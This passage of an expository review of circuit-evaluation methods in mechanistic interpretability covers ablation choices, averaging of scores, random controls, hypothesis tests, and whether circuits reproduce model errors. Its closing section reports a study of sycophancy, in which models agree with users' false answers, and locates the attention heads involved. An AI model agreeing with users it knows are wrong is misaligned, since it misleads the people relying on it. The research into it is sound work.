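The replacement value can have an even larger effect. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models to concentrate a behavior in fewer connections and tests the resulting circuits with activations from counterfactual prompts. When tested with mean ablation instead, two of its docstring circuits, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, had an accuracy of zero, while a third, in Llama-3.2-1B, still reached 92%. The circuits that remained accurate after a change of method generally kept most of the model's connections, which suggests that circuits small enough for people to read are less likely to do so.

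In weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues also found it much easier to get good scores with resampling (swapping in activations from other inputs) than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were less satisfying. Resampling had made the IOI circuit look worse in Miller and colleagues' tests. The results probably differ because Gao and colleagues used each method to search for circuits, while Miller and colleagues re-tested a circuit that others had found with a mix of methods.

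The size of the units in a circuit can change whether a model appears to handle every prompt in a task in much the same way or almost every prompt differently. Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each prompt and measured how much of it consisted of parts that recurred in at least half of the prompts. For one discovery method, the median was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were single neurons.

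Some findings hold when the ablation method changes. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their experiments with mean ablation instead of zero ablation. Gong and colleagues tried four replacement values when searching for the IOI circuit's backup heads. When they ablated one head at a time, the chance of ranking a true backup above another head varied from 60% with zeros to 75% with means. With their own method, which also removes the main heads, it stayed between 94% and 97%.

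A small effect may come from the ablation itself. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, some connections appeared only in circuits for words of a certain frequency. Under resampling, these connections improved accuracy on those words by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than on other words. Under zero ablation, this extra gain was at most 1.2 points and changed sign in two models. But zero ablation had pushed the larger models close to chance, so a real gain would have been hard to detect in them.

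### Averaging over prompts

Papers still differ on whether to average before or after dividing. Arora and colleagues divide one average by another, while *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of models that read both images and text, calculates a ratio for each prompt and then averages the ratios. Averaging the ratios raised the IOI circuit's score so much probably because a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

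In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue for dividing the averages. Discovery methods add up each edge's importance over all the prompts, so it makes sense to score the circuit on the same total. Dividing the averages also gives little weight to prompts with small denominators. This is a good argument for judging a circuit as a whole. But when the prompts come from a log of failures, dividing the averages means that those where the model made the error only narrowly hardly count, even though the customer got the same wrong answer.

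The choice of test prompts also adds noise. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates this noise for test sets of 200 prompts, the same number as in the refund log. The researchers draw two random samples from the 200 prompts, with repeats allowed, and record the difference between the circuit's scores on them. They do this 2,000 times and take the difference that only 5% of the pairs exceed. A smaller difference between two circuits could be due to the prompts alone.

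### How much single prompts differ

Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score varied widely between prompts even with every measurement choice fixed, with the middle half of the scores spanning up to 50 percentage points. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and that the average is high partly because scores far above 100% offset scores below zero.

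uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, went looking for the worst cases. They measured the *KL divergence* between the model's and the circuit's probabilities for the next token, which is 0 when the two agree exactly and grows as the circuit gives less probability to tokens that the model favors. They ran the IOI circuit on a million pairs of an original and a counterfactual sentence, where both sentences had the same place and object. The median divergence was 0.42 and the 99th percentile was 2.49, but the worst pair reached 8.83, over 15 standard deviations above the mean.

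The sentences with the worst results look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and the text ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The full model ranked "Stephen" first, more than 3.4 logits above "Jacob", but the circuit alone ranked "Jacob" first, more than 6.6 logits above "Stephen". In each of the ten worst cases listed, the circuit repeated the giver's name.

Seven of those ten sentences involve a kiss or a necklace, although the dataset has eight possible objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active when a romantic object appears. The wording may matter just as much, since in all ten sentences the two people "had a lot of fun".

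The mean divergence rose from 0.59 to 5.15 when the counterfactual sentence could have a different place and object. These larger figures are hard to reconcile with the outputs listed beside them. In one pair, the reported divergence was 13.50, yet the circuit still ranked the model's answer first, which should not be possible with a divergence that large. The results for sentences with the same place and object are therefore more reliable evidence.

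The greater-than circuit, which completes phrases like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year, did not fail in this way. On matched pairs, its worst divergence was only 0.60, and all of its top answers in the ten worst cases were valid years.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also work out how many prompts a search for bad cases needs. By the same reasoning, if the engineer scores all 200 logged prompts and they are a random sample of such failures, there is a 95% chance that at most 1.5% of similar failures would score worse than the worst one in the log.

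### Why a single prompt's score rises and falls

Scoring a circuit on only the prompt of interest can give a very unstable number. Wu and colleagues show this with a single verb-agreement prompt for GPT-2 small. They ranked the edges by their importance on that prompt and measured how far the recovered fraction was from 1 as they added edges. The distance was 0.267 with 31 edges but rose to about 80 with more, so the circuit's effect was roughly 80 times the size of the model's.

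One cause of the extreme scores is again a small denominator, since the counterfactual input hardly changed the model's output on those prompts. The error before division tended to be smaller on these prompts than on others. Another cause is that when the model's response is weak, the main edges contribute much less than usual while the minor edges contribute about the same, so a circuit of a given size leaves out a larger share of the total.

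The other cause is coincidence. A circuit and a model can compute different functions that happen to agree on one input. Adding edges may then bring the circuit closer to the model in general while moving it away from the model on that input. The good score with 31 edges may have been such a coincidence. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the worst distance found at a given circuit size or any larger one.

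They conclude that the variation between prompts is largely benign. That is convincing for scores of thousands of percent, but it doesn't explain the necklace sentence, where the model had a clear preference, the circuit had the opposite one, and neither the logits nor the KL divergence involves a small denominator.

Wu and colleagues' results also give a reason to expect real failures. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence patterns fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. In one case, they tested a circuit from "The senators like to watch television shows and" on the prompt "The teachers the parent". The full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form, and the prompt's own circuit gave it a probability 0.07 higher. The borrowed circuit gave the wrong form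 a probability 0.22 higher than the right one.

### Why an average is not the share of one failure

The refund heads recover 80% of the shift on average, but that average fits very different sets of prompts. Suppose that on every logged prompt the full model has a logit difference of 2.0 and the fully ablated model has one of −1.0. Each row below gives the heads an average of 1.4:

| Logit difference with the heads alone | Recovered fraction on each prompt | Prompts where the heads alone answer "60" |
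|---|---|---|
| 1.4 on all 200 prompts | 80% on all | 200 |
| 2.0 on 160 prompts, −1.0 on 40 | 100% on 160, 0% on 40 | 160 |
| 3.8 on 100 prompts, −1.0 on 100 | 160% on 100, 0% on 100 | 100 |

In the second and third rows, the heads don't account for 80% of the error on any single prompt. If a customer complains about a prompt that scores 0%, the engineer has to look for the cause outside these heads, because they explain none of that failure.

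The last column follows Zhang and colleagues, who check on each prompt whether the circuit makes the same choice as the full model, even when that choice is wrong. This count distinguishes the three cases, but it describes the log as a whole rather than any single incident.

To explain one incident, the engineer has to run the test on the logged prompt itself. The logit differences are safer than their ratio, especially if the assistant only narrowly preferred "60". A match on one prompt can be a coincidence, so the engineer also needs to repeat the test with larger circuits and on close variants of the prompt. The variants should change details such as the customer's name or the product but keep the sentence structure, since the model may use a different circuit for a differently worded question.

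## Chance, specificity and rival circuits

When the refund engineer ablates the suspected heads, the assistant switches from "60" to "30" on 90 of the 200 logged failures, or 45%. Because damaging almost any part of a model changes some of its answers, the engineer also ablates random sets of heads from outside the circuit. This corrects 12 failures on average, or 6%, so ablating the suspected heads corrects 39 percentage points more than the control.

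This advantage isn't conclusive, because the assistant may need the same heads for everything it does, or a different set of heads may explain the failure just as well.

### Random circuits as a control

A fair control differs from the circuit only in which components it contains. Li and Subramani match their random sets to the circuit in size and in the mix of attention heads and MLP blocks. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, also match the layers. They selected eight attention heads in Pythia-410M that respond to the balance of evidence, using only prompts made of repeated symbols. They then gave the model sixteen short reports, such as "the item is open", and asked whether one state had more support than the other. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while ablating random heads from the same layers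 lowered it by 0.8, a difference that the number and depth of the heads can't explain.

The refund engineer needs many random sets, because an average of 12 corrected prompts doesn't show how often a set does much better by chance. If none of 100 sets corrects 90 prompts or more, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all such sets would. Some of the random heads may carry part of the archived figure, so the 6% may not be pure noise, and 39 points may slightly understate the circuit's own effect.

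Random sets of edges are often too weak a baseline for testing a circuit. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a program to find circuits in GPT-2 small by deleting edges, and compared the circuits for seven behaviors with random subgraphs of equal size. The circuits had between 480 and 1,175 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and the random subgraphs scored zero on all seven behaviors. But a random 4% of the edges will rarely include an unbroken path from the relevant words to the answer, so almost any working circuit would pass this test.

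Some circuits still do no better than a random control. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents software for finding and using circuits, describes an experiment that froze 70% of a model. Using a circuit to choose which 30% to leave unfrozen preserved the coherence of the model's text no better than choosing at random.

### Formal tests of a circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned comparisons with random circuits into statistical tests. Each random circuit is built from complete paths from the model's input to its output, which makes it a stronger baseline. A circuit passes the paper's *sufficiency* test if it matches the full model more closely than at least 90% of random circuits.

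The IOI and greater-than circuits beat random circuits even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit missing a tenth of the edges will usually lack some that are essential to the task. Two circuits from much smaller models, for induction and for Python docstrings, beat random circuits that contained 30% of the edges.

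A circuit passes the *partial necessity* test if ablating it does more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model and so could overlap with it. For the IOI and greater-than circuits, ablating the entire model with replacement activations from counterfactual inputs did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This fits the earlier finding that the IOI circuit's removal effect can exceed 100%. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from ablation is not enough to judge a circuit.

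They also propose three stricter tests, which compare the circuit with an ideal instead of with random circuits:

- *Equivalence* tests whether the circuit preserves the behavior. The circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts, give or take ten percentage points.
- *Independence* tests whether the circuit contains all the relevant information. Once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score on it.
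- *Minimality* tests whether the circuit contains useless edges. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record how much the score changes. Repeating this thousands of times gives the typical effect of a useless edge, which each real edge should exceed.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
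| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Every node in the IOI circuit had passed Wang and colleagues' more lenient minimality test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in that circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

A failure on the equivalence test is hard to interpret, because the test counts how often the circuit scores below the model but doesn't measure by how much. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails. The refund heads would also fail if they produced a logit difference of 1.4 on every prompt where the full model produces 2.0, even though they recover 80% of the shift. A pass can also be misleading. The equivalence and independence tests assume that the circuit is ideal unless the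 data contradict this assumption, called the *null hypothesis*, so a circuit can pass because the researcher tested too few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real flaw.

### Controls that repeat the search

A comparison with random circuits can also mislead because researchers search through many candidates for a circuit that scores well, but pick the random ones without searching. A thorough search can find a high-scoring circuit even when none of the candidates accounts for the failure.

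*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for how many there were, so some looked significant by chance. The 2025 paper demonstrates the same error on a language model that has random weights and so has learned nothing. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier could predict this from the activations better than chance.

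Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove the spurious correlations, but a method could still find information that the network doesn't use, because even a random network carries information about its input from layer to layer. The paper cites studies in which circuit discovery, sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction all gave plausible explanations of random networks. One case was the flexible mapping that reached an IIA of 100% on the IOI task.

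The proposed remedy is to run the same method on a comparison network that lacks the mechanism. This could be the same architecture with random weights, the trained model with one block randomized, or a checkpoint from early in training. Twenty comparison networks are enough for a basic test, because if the real result beats all of them, the p-value is 1/21, just under 5%. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good under the null hypothesis. For the refund failure, a fully random network would be a weak control because it would have no consistent preference for "60" to explain.

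Another option is to keep the model and scramble the labels in the data. Li, Khargonekar and Shen used matched pairs of prompts, one containing a symbol 150 times and the other 50 times. In each of 99 trials, they randomly swapped the "high" and "low" labels within pairs and repeated the entire selection, including ranking the heads, drawing up a shortlist, searching it for the best set and computing the replacement activations. No trial matched the score from the real labels, so the p-value was (0 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 trials.

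The scrambled-label test is good evidence that the search was not creating an effect out of noise, but weaker evidence for the particular heads it found. The score depends on how much of the difference between "high" and "low" prompts the heads account for. Scrambling the labels should remove almost all of that difference, so the scrambled searches had little to find. Li, Khargonekar and Shen caution that the result does not show that the mechanism is unique. They could run the test on only one of their four types of prompt, because the others did not vary enough.

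*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compares two controls for directions in a model's activations that supposedly carry a cue. One is a random direction with the same statistical profile as the activations. The other, which proved stricter, is a direction found by repeating the fitting procedure on shuffled labels. The refund engineer could do something similar, since each logged prompt has a counterfactual partner with an archived figure of 30. The engineer would randomly swap which member of each pair counts as the failure, then search for heads again from the beginning.

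### Does the circuit belong to one task?

A circuit can beat every random control because the model uses it for almost every task. Li and Subramani tested for this in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, using six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about colors, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of nodes with the highest estimated importance. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes that appeared for at least half of the prompts. They then ablated it on 200 other prompts and compared the damage with that from a matched random set:

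necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

When the nodes were whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks), necessity was clearly positive for every task except Boolean logic. Most of these circuits were successful by the usual standards.

Li and Subramani then ablated each task's circuit while the model did the other tasks. Their *specificity gap* is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average accuracy it loses when each of the other five tasks' circuits is ablated. (Khadka uses "specificity" for the comparison with random subgraphs.) They ran everything with two discovery methods. EAP-IG estimates importance from the model's gradients, while RelP passes credit for the output backward through the layers.

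| Nodes | Discovery method | Specificity gap (percentage points) | Share of a prompt's circuit that recurs in the task (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 88.6% |
| Components | RelP | 5.4 | 78.4% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 4.5% |

The component circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. The neuron circuits were much more specific, except the one for IOI, whose removal left accuracy on that task unchanged. However, the neuron circuits were not consistent from one prompt to the next. In a smaller test on Gemma-2-2B, learned features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

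The component circuits were unspecific largely because they shared so many MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. For most tasks, even ablating only the components unique to that task's circuit hurt other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition was an exception, as its unique components accounted for 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks.

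Li and Subramani point out that this sharing may be a real property of models, which could do many tasks by reusing a few general operations, so a small gap doesn't mean the circuit is wrong. Their ablations also disabled whole components, and a head that the assistant needs for many tasks could still carry the specific information that caused one failure.

To check the refund heads, the engineer can ablate them while the assistant answers questions it normally gets right, such as the delivery time or the price of an item. If it then gets these wrong, the heads probably copy numbers in general. They would still be part of how "60" got into the answer, but whatever directed them to the archived policy would distinguish the failure from the correct answers.

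### Different circuits for the same behavior

The two discovery methods often found different circuits for the same task. Their component circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. For circuits of equal size, this means about 37% of each circuit's components are shared. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

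Several circuits can also pass the same tests perfectly. In a 2025 study that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* summarizes, Méloux and colleagues listed every possible explanation of small networks trained on Boolean functions. They found multiple circuits that made no errors, multiple interpretations of a single circuit, and multiple algorithms that aligned with a single network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that preferring the smallest faithful circuit still left more than one candidate, and it recommends reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence.

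Faithfulness scores are an unreliable way to choose between rival circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of the same size and shows that the one with the higher faithfulness score can reproduce the behavior less well on new prompts.

However, rival circuits can share the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with its word-copying task. The researchers used five sets of words: four frequency bands, from rare to common, and a mixture. They searched for a circuit three times with each set in each of five Pythia models, giving 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band overlapped by 0.39 on average, and two from different bands by 0.37.

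Despite these differences, the circuits seemed to do the same thing. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuit improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, and swapping activations between bands gave the predicted answer at least 94% of the time.

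To check that the test could detect different mechanisms, the researchers also trained small transformers to use two. Depending on the first token, these models had to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed two distinct routes, connections from one route's circuit gave no benefit on the other. This control makes the main result convincing for the copying task. A partial replication on verb agreement was consistent with that result, but both tasks are simple, and the main experiments varied only the frequency of the words.

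In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) reached the opposite conclusion after varying the analysis instead of the inputs. He applied combinations of previously used discovery methods, ablations, scores and other settings to IOI in GPT-2 small. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges. The behavior was mainly in the model's early layers according to about 48% of the circuits, and mainly in the late layers according to 44%.

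Mahale also checked whether the circuits gave correct answers on the same examples. They agreed on 60% of the examples, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits were not different descriptions of one mechanism.

That conclusion seems too strong, because many of the circuits barely worked. A third of them had only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits got only about half the examples right. Circuit size also caused much of the disagreement. When each description gave the main layers and a size category, two randomly chosen descriptions differed 73% of the time. With size held fixed and left out of the description, they differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The remaining disagreement is serious for anyone who wants to report where a behavior comes from.

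The two studies also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, pairs of circuits in the four larger models were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. But two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. Circuits may therefore use the same mechanism and still fail on different prompts. For example, two rival circuits for the refund error could each recover 80% of the shift on average while accounting for different customers' complaints.

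*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running at least three searches and keeping the connections that appear in most of them. Repeated searches can differ because the search is unstable, because several subgraphs work equally well, or because the model has several independent routes to the same output. The study's results support the first two explanations, but establishing the third would require ablating several circuits.

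Independent routes to the same error matter most when the goal is a repair. If the refund engineer finds two rival circuits, the next experiment is to ablate each one separately and then both together. If ablating either one corrects about as many prompts as ablating both, they probably belong to one mechanism. If only the joint ablation removes most of the error, they are probably redundant routes, as in an OR gate, and the engineer will need to disable both.

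## How much of actual failures circuits have explained

Researchers have seldom checked whether the circuits that explain a model's successes also produce its mistakes. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues checked this for a range of circuits and found that most did much worse on the model's mistakes than on its correct answers.

### Error reproduction

For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues list the possible answers and take the one with the highest logit as the choice, both for the full model and for the circuit run alone. They then calculate two scores:

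- *Correct agreement* is the share of the model's correct answers that the circuit also gives.
- *Error reproduction* is the share of the model's errors on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

A circuit gets no credit for an error if it gives the right answer, or if it gives a different wrong one.

A circuit can do badly on error reproduction and still look excellent by the usual score. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 prompts correctly. The logit difference here is the right token's logit minus the wrong token's, and suppose it is zero when everything is ablated. (These numbers are invented.)

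| Prompts | Average logit difference, full model | Average logit difference, circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| 80 that the model gets right | 2.75 | 2.2 |
| 17 errors that the circuit does not reproduce | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 errors that the circuit reproduces | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| All 100 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The circuit recovers 95% of the model's average logit difference but reproduces only 3 of its 20 errors, or 15%. Its average logit difference is lower than the model's on the 80 prompts the model gets right, but it makes up most of that shortfall by correctly answering 17 prompts the model gets wrong. If it also answers the other 80 correctly, it is more accurate than the model.

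The real IOI circuit is close to this invented one. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested Wang and colleagues' 26 heads on all of these errors and on 10,000 of the correct answers, along with circuits from three automated methods. With mean ablation, the results were:

| Circuit | Recovered fraction | Correct agreement | Error reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
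| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC (402 edges) | 117% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG (6,498 edges) | 99% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (about 260 edges) | 149% | 98.3% | 11.4% |

This task has only two candidate names, so choosing between them at random would reproduce half of the model's errors. All four circuits reproduce fewer than half because they tend to output the right name even where the model doesn't.

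The search objective does not explain why the circuits reproduced errors less well than correct answers. All three automated methods were set up to match the model's full output distribution, including its mistakes, and none specifically rewarded correct answers. The rarity of errors is a more plausible cause, since the model got only about 1% of the IOI prompts used for the search wrong. But the gap also appeared on the harder set of school science questions, where Gemma-2 2B got 38% of the search prompts wrong. There, a circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the model's correct choices and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues also repeated one of the IOI searches with half of the total weight on errors. Error reproduction rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

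Another possible cause is that models make many of their errors by a narrow margin, where a small disturbance can change the answer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that the model had preferred by about the same margin. Narrow margins explained much of the gap on the science questions. One Llama-3.1 8B circuit matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers overall but 46.7% of the narrow ones, which is lower than the 54.9% of errors it matched. Margins explained very little on the IOI task, where Wang and colleagues' circuit matched 94.9% of the narrow correct answers but 14.8% of the narrow errors.

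Circuits reproduced the model's errors best on the docstring task, where the model chooses among 14 candidates and gets about 35% of prompts wrong. A circuit of 500 edges reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. With mean ablation, its recovered fraction was 65%, the lowest of the four docstring circuits. The two circuits with recovered fractions near 100% reproduced only 36% and 37% of the errors, so choosing among the four by faithfulness would have ruled out the most useful circuit for studying errors.

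On the IOI task, the highest error reproduction among these circuits was 51.4%, for the EAP-IG circuit with resample ablation. Resampling also raised error reproduction for Wang and colleagues' heads, from 15.2% to 40.6%, but lowered their correct agreement by about eight points. In the docstring circuit that researchers found by hand, resampling shrank the gap between the two scores from 41 points to 8, almost entirely because correct agreement fell. A small gap can therefore mean that a circuit does badly on both scores, which is why Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both, for several circuit sizes, with the number of prompts used for each.

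The refund log has the opposite problem, because it contains only errors. A "circuit" that answered "60" to every question would reproduce all 200 errors. To calculate correct agreement, the engineer has to add prompts on which the assistant gives the right deadline.

### Restoring the missing errors

A circuit may fail to reproduce a model's errors because the errors are noise, or because it lacks the components that cause them. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by adding components to the IOI circuit until it made the model's mistakes. They considered 3,574 combinations of an attention head and a token position. At each step, they used gradients to pick promising additions, tested those directly, and kept the ones that most improved error reproduction. The search penalized losing correct answers and adding components.

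The final circuit has 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points, although it fell by 0.85 on a smaller fresh sample. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Biasing the original circuit toward the repeated name, with the same loss of correct answers, reproduced 20%. Most of the errors therefore come from identifiable computation outside the published circuit. However, the expanded circuit is more than three times as large and still fails to reproduce 56 of the 225 errors.

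Zhang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small produced the wrong name in the 137 errors that the additions had recovered. In one example, the model completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". The S-inhibition heads should steer the name movers away from the repeated name, but some of the added heads carry information about the object, here the bone, which changes the input to the S-inhibition heads. The name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it. Inserting only this altered inhibition signal into the original circuit produced the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

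To test the role of the object, they replaced the information that the added heads take from it with information from the same sentence with a snack as the object. This restored the right name on 107 prompts. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed during the replacement, 68 of those corrections disappeared but 39 remained, so the object must also act by some other route. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had suspected something similar after seeing the IOI circuit fail on sentences about necklaces and kisses.

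The second mechanism begins in the first layer, where five of the added heads alter the representation of the right name, making the name harder for later heads to retrieve. Inserting only this change produced the error on 35 prompts. Since 120 and 35 add up to 155, which is 18 more than the 137 errors, either mechanism alone is enough to produce the error on at least 18 prompts.

### Features that go with failure

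An engineer can also start with the errors and look for internal activity that accompanies them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) did this for GPT-2 small, which failed on 61 of 300 IOI sentences. The paper compared the average activity of 24,576 sparse-autoencoder features in the middle of the model on failures with their average activity on successes.

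One feature was about 56 times as active on the failures as on the successes. Its automatically generated label mentions cryptographic keys, but it responds almost only to sentences in which somebody gives "the keys" to somebody else. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of those 45 sentences (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). One possible explanation is that the word "keys" activates an irrelevant concept, which then interferes with finding the name.

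Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested that explanation in three ways:

- They removed the feature's contribution at every position in the 45 sentences. The number of correct answers went from three to two.
- They tried to predict failures from the model's raw activations, without the autoencoder. This worked as well as using the 100 most discriminating features.
- They generated new sets of sentences with different random seeds. Across five seeds, GPT-2 small always failed at least 75% of the "keys" sentences, but this feature was the strongest correlate in only one of the five.

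The word's effect is therefore real, but the feature only correlates with it. The failed ablation doesn't rule out every internal cause, since several features may jointly cause the failures or the damage may occur in an earlier layer. It does show that a strong correlation establishes little, because the feature in the dictionary that correlated best with failure accounted for none of the failures when the researchers removed it.

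The failure rate of 20% in this study is also far above the 0.9% that Zhang and colleagues measured for the same model. The studies use different sentences and define an error differently. Zhang and colleagues compare only the two names. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write freely and count any first word other than the right name as a failure, so a harmless "the" would count. Many of the "keys" failures may therefore not involve confusing the two names. A circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" could not explain a failure in which the model preferred a third word to both.

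### Choosing the contrast for a failure

In the refund example, the contrast is obvious because the assistant wrote "60" where it should have written "30". Most real failures occur in longer texts, where someone must first decide which word was the mistake and what the model should have written instead. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attempted this for 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks covering instruction following, math, coding and multi-step tasks with software tools.

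They required three things of each failure. First, they had to find the earliest token at which the response left a correct path. Four language models proposed candidates, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two agreed. Second, substituting some rival token at that point had to put the response back on a correct path. Third, the wrong token's logit had to exceed the rival's by more than 1, so that small numerical errors could not explain the preference.

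Only about a fifth of the failures met all three requirements:

| Benchmark | Failures | Share with a usable pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 265 | 20.8% |
| Tool use (GAIA2) | 300 | 17.0% |
| Math (MATH) | 91 | 40.7% |
| Coding (EvalPlus) | 270 | 19.6% |

The second requirement excluded the most cases, including about two thirds of the failures in instruction following and tool use. In many of these, changing one token would not have helped because the model could not complete the task or because its mistakes accumulated over many steps. Most of the remaining failures involve a single decisive mistake, and these are presumably the easiest to explain.

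For each remaining failure, Tan and colleagues subtracted the right token's logit from the wrong token's and passed the difference backward through the layers, dividing it among the input tokens. In one case, the prompt asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas, and the smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted heavily against the comma, as it did in a larger model that handles the instruction correctly, but in the smallest model it did not. Giving too little weight to a relevant word was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

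Two annotators judged whether the result revealed why the model had made each mistake. If the input tokens were not informative, they looked at a graph of how the influence moved between layers. In a detailed analysis of 57 failures, the input tokens were informative for 34. The graph helped with some of the others, but many math failures remained unexplained. In one, the model had to continue a calculation of 1.0175 to the twentieth power and chose the wrong digit. The method could not show how the model computed the power because it did not break the layers down into neurons.

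In an early round of labeling, the annotators identified a pattern in 18 of 21 instruction-following cases, 12 of 19 coding cases and 5 of 16 math cases. If these proportions held for every failure with a usable pair of tokens, the method would have been informative for roughly 18% of all instruction-following failures, 12% of coding failures and 13% of math failures. These estimates depend on the annotators' judgment. They put coding cases in the same category only 47% of the time before discussing their definitions, and 88% of the time afterward.

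An attribution of this kind also explains less than a circuit would. On 60 of the failures, Tan and colleagues hid the most influential input tokens one at a time, and hiding 1.7 tokens on average was enough to change the model's wrong answer. That confirms that those tokens contributed to the wrong answer, but not that the model would have answered correctly without them. In the refund case, the same test would identify the "60" in the archived policy, which the engineer already knows about, but not the components that copied the number.

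The choice of rival token had a limited effect on the results. Tan and colleagues repeated the analysis for 12 failures, using three other plausible rivals for each, and on average 7.5 of the ten most influential tokens stayed the same. Most failures had no suitable rival, which is a bigger limitation.

### Sycophancy in twelve models

When a model's failure is giving in to a user, researchers can measure how often it happens. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studies *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Each prompt contains an answer to a trivia question, followed by "Am I correct?" In each of twelve models, many of the attention heads that respond most strongly to a user's false belief are also among those that respond most strongly to false statements in general. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 208 heads are in both groups.

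To test whether these heads are sufficient, Pandey ablated every attention head and then restored the shared ones, starting with the strongest. At each step, he counted how often the model agreed with false answers on 100 prompts. The table gives the results for four models. The percentage-point changes are calculated from the rates and multiples he reports.

| Model | Rate in the full model | Heads needed for at least 80% of that rate | Highest rate, as a multiple of the full model's | Change in percentage points |
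|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32% | 2 | 1.8 | +26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10% | 1 | 7.9 | +69 |
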